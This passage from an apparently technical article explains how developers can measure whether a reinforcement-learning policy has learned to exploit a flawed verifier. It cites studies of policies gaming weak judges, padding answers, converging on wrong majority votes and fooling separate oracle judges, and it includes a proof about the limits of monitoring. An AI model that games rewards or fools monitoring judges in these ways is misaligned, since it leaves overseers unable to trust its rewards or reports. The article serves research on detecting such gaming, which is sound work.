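Changing a problem's numbers does not always make invalid reasoning produce a wrong answer. Another AIME problem concerns a rhombus ABCD centred at the origin, with its corners on the curve x²/20 − y²/24 = 1. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus, which is 480. In a solution that Wen and colleagues reproduce, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, for which BD² would be 960. It then gave a corner the wrong coordinates, which halved the result to 480.

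The correct method and the faulty one both give 4pq/(q − p) when 20 and 24 are replaced with any positive numbers p and q, where p < q. The faulty method would therefore get every answer right on a test with thousands of new values. Asking for BD² when ABCD is a square, with the original values, would expose the error, because the right answer is 960 and the faulty method would still give 480.

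## What measurements show that a policy has learned an exploit?

To show that a policy has learned an exploit, a developer needs evidence for three claims: the verifier rewards wrong answers, training has made these rewarded errors more frequent, and the verifier's flaw caused the increase. Held-out accuracy is not direct evidence for any of them. Grading the training rollouts independently shows whether the verifier rewards wrong answers. Comparing the policy with the base model on the same problems shows whether rewarded errors have become more frequent. A parallel training run that changes only the verifier tests whether the flaw caused the increase.

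### Measuring each claim

Independent grading means running a more reliable check on rollouts that the verifier has already scored. To find false positives, the check only has to cover the rewarded rollouts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) calls a response an exploit candidate if a loose verifier accepts it and a strict one rejects it.

Ray ran 100 invented arithmetic responses through Hugging Face's Math-Verify checker, which accepted 10 of the 60 that Ray had labelled incorrect. All ten mentioned the reference number in ordinary prose without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected all ten, but it parsed only 76 percent of the responses, while Math-Verify parsed 90 percent. Whether those ten answers deserve credit depends on the rule the developer meant to enforce, so someone has to read the cases where the two checkers disagree before counting them as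 errors.

A gap between training reward and held-out accuracy doesn't show that a policy has learned an exploit, because the two can diverge without one. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes through the data. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed near 72 percent. They conclude that the policy was solving the same training problems more reliably, which doesn't require an exploit. Scoring those rollouts with an oracle reward would distinguish more reliable solving from an exploit, as it did for Huang and colleagues.

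To test for an increase, the developer grades the base model's responses to the same problems, using the same prompt and sampling settings. The most direct measure is the number of rewarded wrong answers per 100 rollouts, or 100(1 − a)f in the earlier notation. This number rose from 1 to 7 in the first invented run. The share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong is a less direct measure because it falls when the policy solves more problems while the number of rewarded wrong answers stays constant.

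Even a clear increase doesn't show that the verifier's flaw caused it, since training can change a policy's errors in other ways. A parallel run with the same starting model, problems and settings but a better verifier shows what would have happened without the flaw.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* has evidence for all three claims, although its task was explaining access decisions. An exact program scored every rollout alongside the faulty verifier. When that verifier couldn't detect unnecessary reasons, the number of features the policy cited reached 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in another. In a control run with the exact reward, the number fell from 5.3 to 3.9. A differently built verifier that also ignored unnecessary reasons led to padding too. None of the other faulty verifiers raised the number above its starting range.

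### Rewarded errors that training did not increase

Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used a similar design for Python programming and found many rewarded errors but no learned exploit. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main tests and thresholds before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using five random seeds for each of two verifiers. The leaky verifier ran the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, while the hardened verifier ran about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang scored all the trained models on 292 held-out tasks using the larger type of test suite.

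The leaky runs earned 8.37 points more training reward, but the hardened runs scored only 0.20 points higher on the held-out tasks. The 95 percent upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both sets of runs improved on the base model.

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones may not be wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 rewarded programs with this result. About 48 percent were wrong, compared with 69 percent under an earlier version of the audit rules. The rest included correct code that a faulty test had rejected and programs that had run out of time or memory, so a developer who counts every disagreement between the tests as an error can greatly overstate the problem.

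The verifier was therefore rewarding incorrect programs, but their share did not grow measurably. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference well within the margin of error.

The base model made the same mistakes before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it and recorded how often the original tests accepted a program that the extra tests rejected. The tasks where this happened most were largely those where training later rewarded errors (rank correlation 0.80). Zhang also examined 11 persistent errors across three model families. For nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the base models' accepted errors as among the trained models'.

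Zhang calls this selection rather than learning. The weak tests inflate the reward from the first steps by accepting wrong programs that the model already writes, but training doesn't teach the model to write more of them.

GRPO had opportunities to reinforce the errors. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to those programs. The errors may have had too little in common for training to amplify them. For the largest persistent error, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. A targeted search found no signs of hacking in any of the three model families.

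Zhang also trained two of the families for 800 steps and again found no growth. The evidence is strong only for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. In the Llama-3.2-1B runs, Zhang would have had a roughly 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so larger models or longer tasks might give a different result.

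### How much of the new credit is wrong?

Another way to detect an exploit's growth is to examine only the answers that the verifier has recently started to accept. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model identified which criteria each response met.

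Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then checked these new credits. The researchers counted a new credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

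| Questions | Wrong share of new credit, weak judge | Wrong share of new credit, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. For each type of question, the two runs differed only in the judge, which is good evidence that the weak judge caused the growth in wrong credit. The panel is a stronger reference than the weak judge, but it can still be wrong.

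A developer can compute the same quantity for math answers. Let V_t be 1 if the verifier accepts the policy's answer to a problem at checkpoint t, and 0 otherwise. Let O_t be 1 if an independent check finds that answer right. The share of new credit that is wrong is

E_t = Σ V_t(1 − V_{t−1})(1 − O_t) / Σ V_t(1 − V_{t−1})

where both sums run over the same fixed set of problems. The numerator counts newly accepted wrong answers, and the denominator counts all newly accepted answers. This invented example shows why the counts matter as well as the share:

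| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Newly accepted answers | 120 | 60 |
| Newly accepted answers that are wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong share, E | 25% | 50% |

The share doubles although the number of new errors stays the same, because the policy is running out of problems it can newly solve. Random sampling also produces new credit without learning, since a policy may by chance miss a problem at one checkpoint and solve it at the next. To measure this effect, a developer can draw two sets of answers from one checkpoint and compute E as if they came from successive checkpoints.

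A simpler measure for a whole run is the increase in rewarded errors divided by the increase in reward. In the first invented run, this ratio is (0.070 − 0.010)/(0.6875 − 0.485) ≈ 0.30, so about 30 percent of the added reward came from wrong answers.

### What the training record cannot reveal

All these measurements need information about correctness that doesn't come from the training verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that such information is necessary in general. They imagine a monitor that has the complete training record, including every prompt, response and reward, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The record's only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. For simplicity, they assume the verifier never rejects a right answer.

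Their proof compares two possible worlds. In one, every accepted answer is right, and in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training follows the same course and the record can't distinguish them. This has three consequences:

- A monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often in both worlds, so it can't detect accepted errors.
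- Even a monitor that knows some accepted answers are wrong can't guarantee the correct label for any particular one. For each accepted answer, there is a possible world in which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time.
- No automatic correction that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing the number of right answers. An update that does this in one world would do the opposite in a world where the right and wrong answers had changed places.

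These results limit what a monitor can guarantee across all possible worlds, but training logs are still useful to someone who knows mathematics. If a policy starts to answer every question with a comma, a developer knows the answers are wrong, though that knowledge comes from outside the logs. An independently graded held-out test also adds information, but only about the held-out answers.

Moya and colleagues also derive the condition under which accuracy falls as reward rises. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy is then p(1 − q), and it falls when

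p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

A growing share of errors therefore does not by itself reduce accuracy. This is why accuracy could rise in the first invented run while q grew from about 2 to 10 percent.

In an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the verifier checked only the last two digits of a longer answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of test answers, but only 2.2 percent were right. When a correction based on the true labels of a random quarter of accepted training answers was then added, 95.2 percent of test answers were right. The exploit was unusually easy to learn because the earlier fine-tuning had included examples of it, but the result suggests that auditing only some answers can be enough to counter an exploit.

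### Which tests separate the explanations?

Auditing the training rollouts can reveal an exploit, but it doesn't explain why held-out accuracy rose. The table shows what each of five explanations predicts for five tests. "Elicitation" means that training strengthens a useful habit without any information from the reward. A dagger (†) marks a result that would not reliably distinguish an explanation from better mathematics. Several explanations can be true of the same run.

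| Test | Better mathematics | Recall | Format | Elicitation | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second extractor on stored held-out answers | Gain stays | Gain stays † | Gain shrinks | Gain stays † | Gain shrinks only if the exploit fooled the first extractor but not the second † |
| New problems | Gain stays | Gain shrinks | Gain stays † | Gain stays where the habit helps † | Gain can stay if the grader shares the flaw † |
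| Random-reward run | Smaller gain than in the real run | Possibly a similar gain | Possibly a similar gain | Similar gain | Smaller gain than in the real run † |
| Another model family | Usually a gain | Gain only if that family saw the problems | Gain only if its base model misses the format | Often no gain | Depends on whether the policy finds the flaw † |
| Independent grading of training rollouts | No growth in rewarded errors | No growth † | No growth † | No growth † | Rewarded errors grow |

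Independent grading of the rollouts is the only test that directly distinguishes an exploit from the other four explanations. A developer who also wants to know why accuracy rose needs the other tests, because independent grading doesn't distinguish among those four.

A policy can beat the random-reward run and still have learned an exploit. Rescoring stored answers and testing on new problems can also miss an exploit if the policy uses it only on training problems. None of the five tests checks the reasoning behind a right answer. Checking that reasoning requires a method such as TRACE.

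Repeating the training with a second model family is a better test of the accuracy gain than of an exploit, because one model may never find a flaw that another exploits. The test is still valuable because it is uncommon. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and contamination and spurious rewards make gains in that family hard to interpret.

### How many answers to check

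Small benchmarks give imprecise measures of accuracy. With 30 problems, one sample per problem and an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of about 13 points. Sampling more answers per problem removes some of this uncertainty, but not the part that comes from the choice of problems. A policy that always solves 15 of the problems and never solves the other 15 will score 50 percent every time, but it might score differently on a different set of 30.

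An audit of rewarded rollouts has similar limits. Suppose a developer checks 300 at random and finds no false positives. If the true share of false positives is u, the probability of this result is (1 − u)^300, which is 5 percent when u is about 1 percent. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of rewarded rollouts are false positives.

That bound applies to the share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong, not to the false-positive rate f. If the reward is 0.69 and 35 percent of all rollouts are wrong, f could still be about 2 percent. But auditing 300 rollouts is enough to reveal the exploit in the first invented run, since the audit would find, on average, about 6 errors before training and 31 afterwards.

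The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but rollouts for the same problem often share an error. In Zhang's audit of 2,821 programs, 48 percent were genuinely wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 36 to 61 percent, about as wide as it would be for 66 independent programs. Checking one rollout per problem reduces this clustering but measures something different, because every problem then counts equally. When every task in Zhang's audit counts equally, the average share of genuinely wrong programs is 81 percent.

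If the sample from the base model is small, an error that the model already made before training can also appear to have been learned during training. On one task, Zhang's audit before training found no errors among the four accepted programs, but during training more than half of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. The audit is weak evidence that such errors were rare before training, since with only four programs the 95 percent interval for the error rate extends to 60 percent.

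A random sample may contain few rollouts from the hardest problems, where GRPO reinforces accepted errors most strongly. A developer can therefore take a separate sample from groups in which the verifier accepted only one or two rollouts. This sample's error rate won't represent the whole run, but the sample is a sensible place to look for an exploit.

### Problems lost behind a rising average

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports the majority-vote training mentioned earlier, in which average accuracy hid losses on many problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, even though the model got worse at 53.8 percent of the problems and newly learned only 0.2 percent. The score rose mainly because the model answered more reliably on problems it could already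 solve.

Converging on a wrong majority is a learned exploit by the definition used here. Lin and colleagues found that on the MATH-500 problems the Llama model lost or never solved, the right answer initially won about 58 percent of the votes but almost never won by the final third of training. A majority vote is a much weaker verifier than a comparison with a reference answer, so such large losses may be rarer in ordinary RLVR.

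A policy can stop solving problems it once solved without exploiting the verifier. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined an RLVR run in which the policy solved 91 of 150 problems at step 50. By step 275, it no longer solved 33 of those 91 and solved no new ones. It got none of the 33 right in up to 2,048 samples each, but it solved each of 33 comparison problems within 64 samples. Such losses are therefore a reason to inspect the rewarded answers, but they are not in themselves evidence of an exploit.

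Many apparent losses are sampling noise. If a policy has a 50% chance of solving each problem at both of two checkpoints, taking one sample per problem at each checkpoint will make about a quarter of the problems look lost and another quarter look newly solved. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that difficulty labels based on few samples were unreliable for individual problems. Counting lost problems accurately therefore takes many samples per problem at both checkpoints.

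### When the oracle is wrong

A language model used as the oracle can have the same weaknesses as the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which language models accepted wrong responses consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of them on average, and GPT-4o, the oracle in Huang and colleagues' experiments, accepted 14.6 percent. An oracle with this fault would undercount exploits of the kind Huang and colleagues found.

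A policy can also learn to fool an oracle that never gives it a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained with one judge but also fooled a separate judge meant to measure true quality. Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

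The errors of stronger models may be especially hard to catch. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the weak tests. It rated a correct program above a wrong one about 89 percent of the time when the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had written the programs, but about 62 percent of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50 percent. Another leading model did about as badly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs. This suggests that the errors were hard to spot, although the experiment couldn't rule out that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also biased towards its own work.

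In mathematics, a developer can test the oracle by having people check a sample of its verdicts. The sample should include answers that both the verifier and the oracle accepted, because a wrong answer that both accept will not appear among their disagreements.
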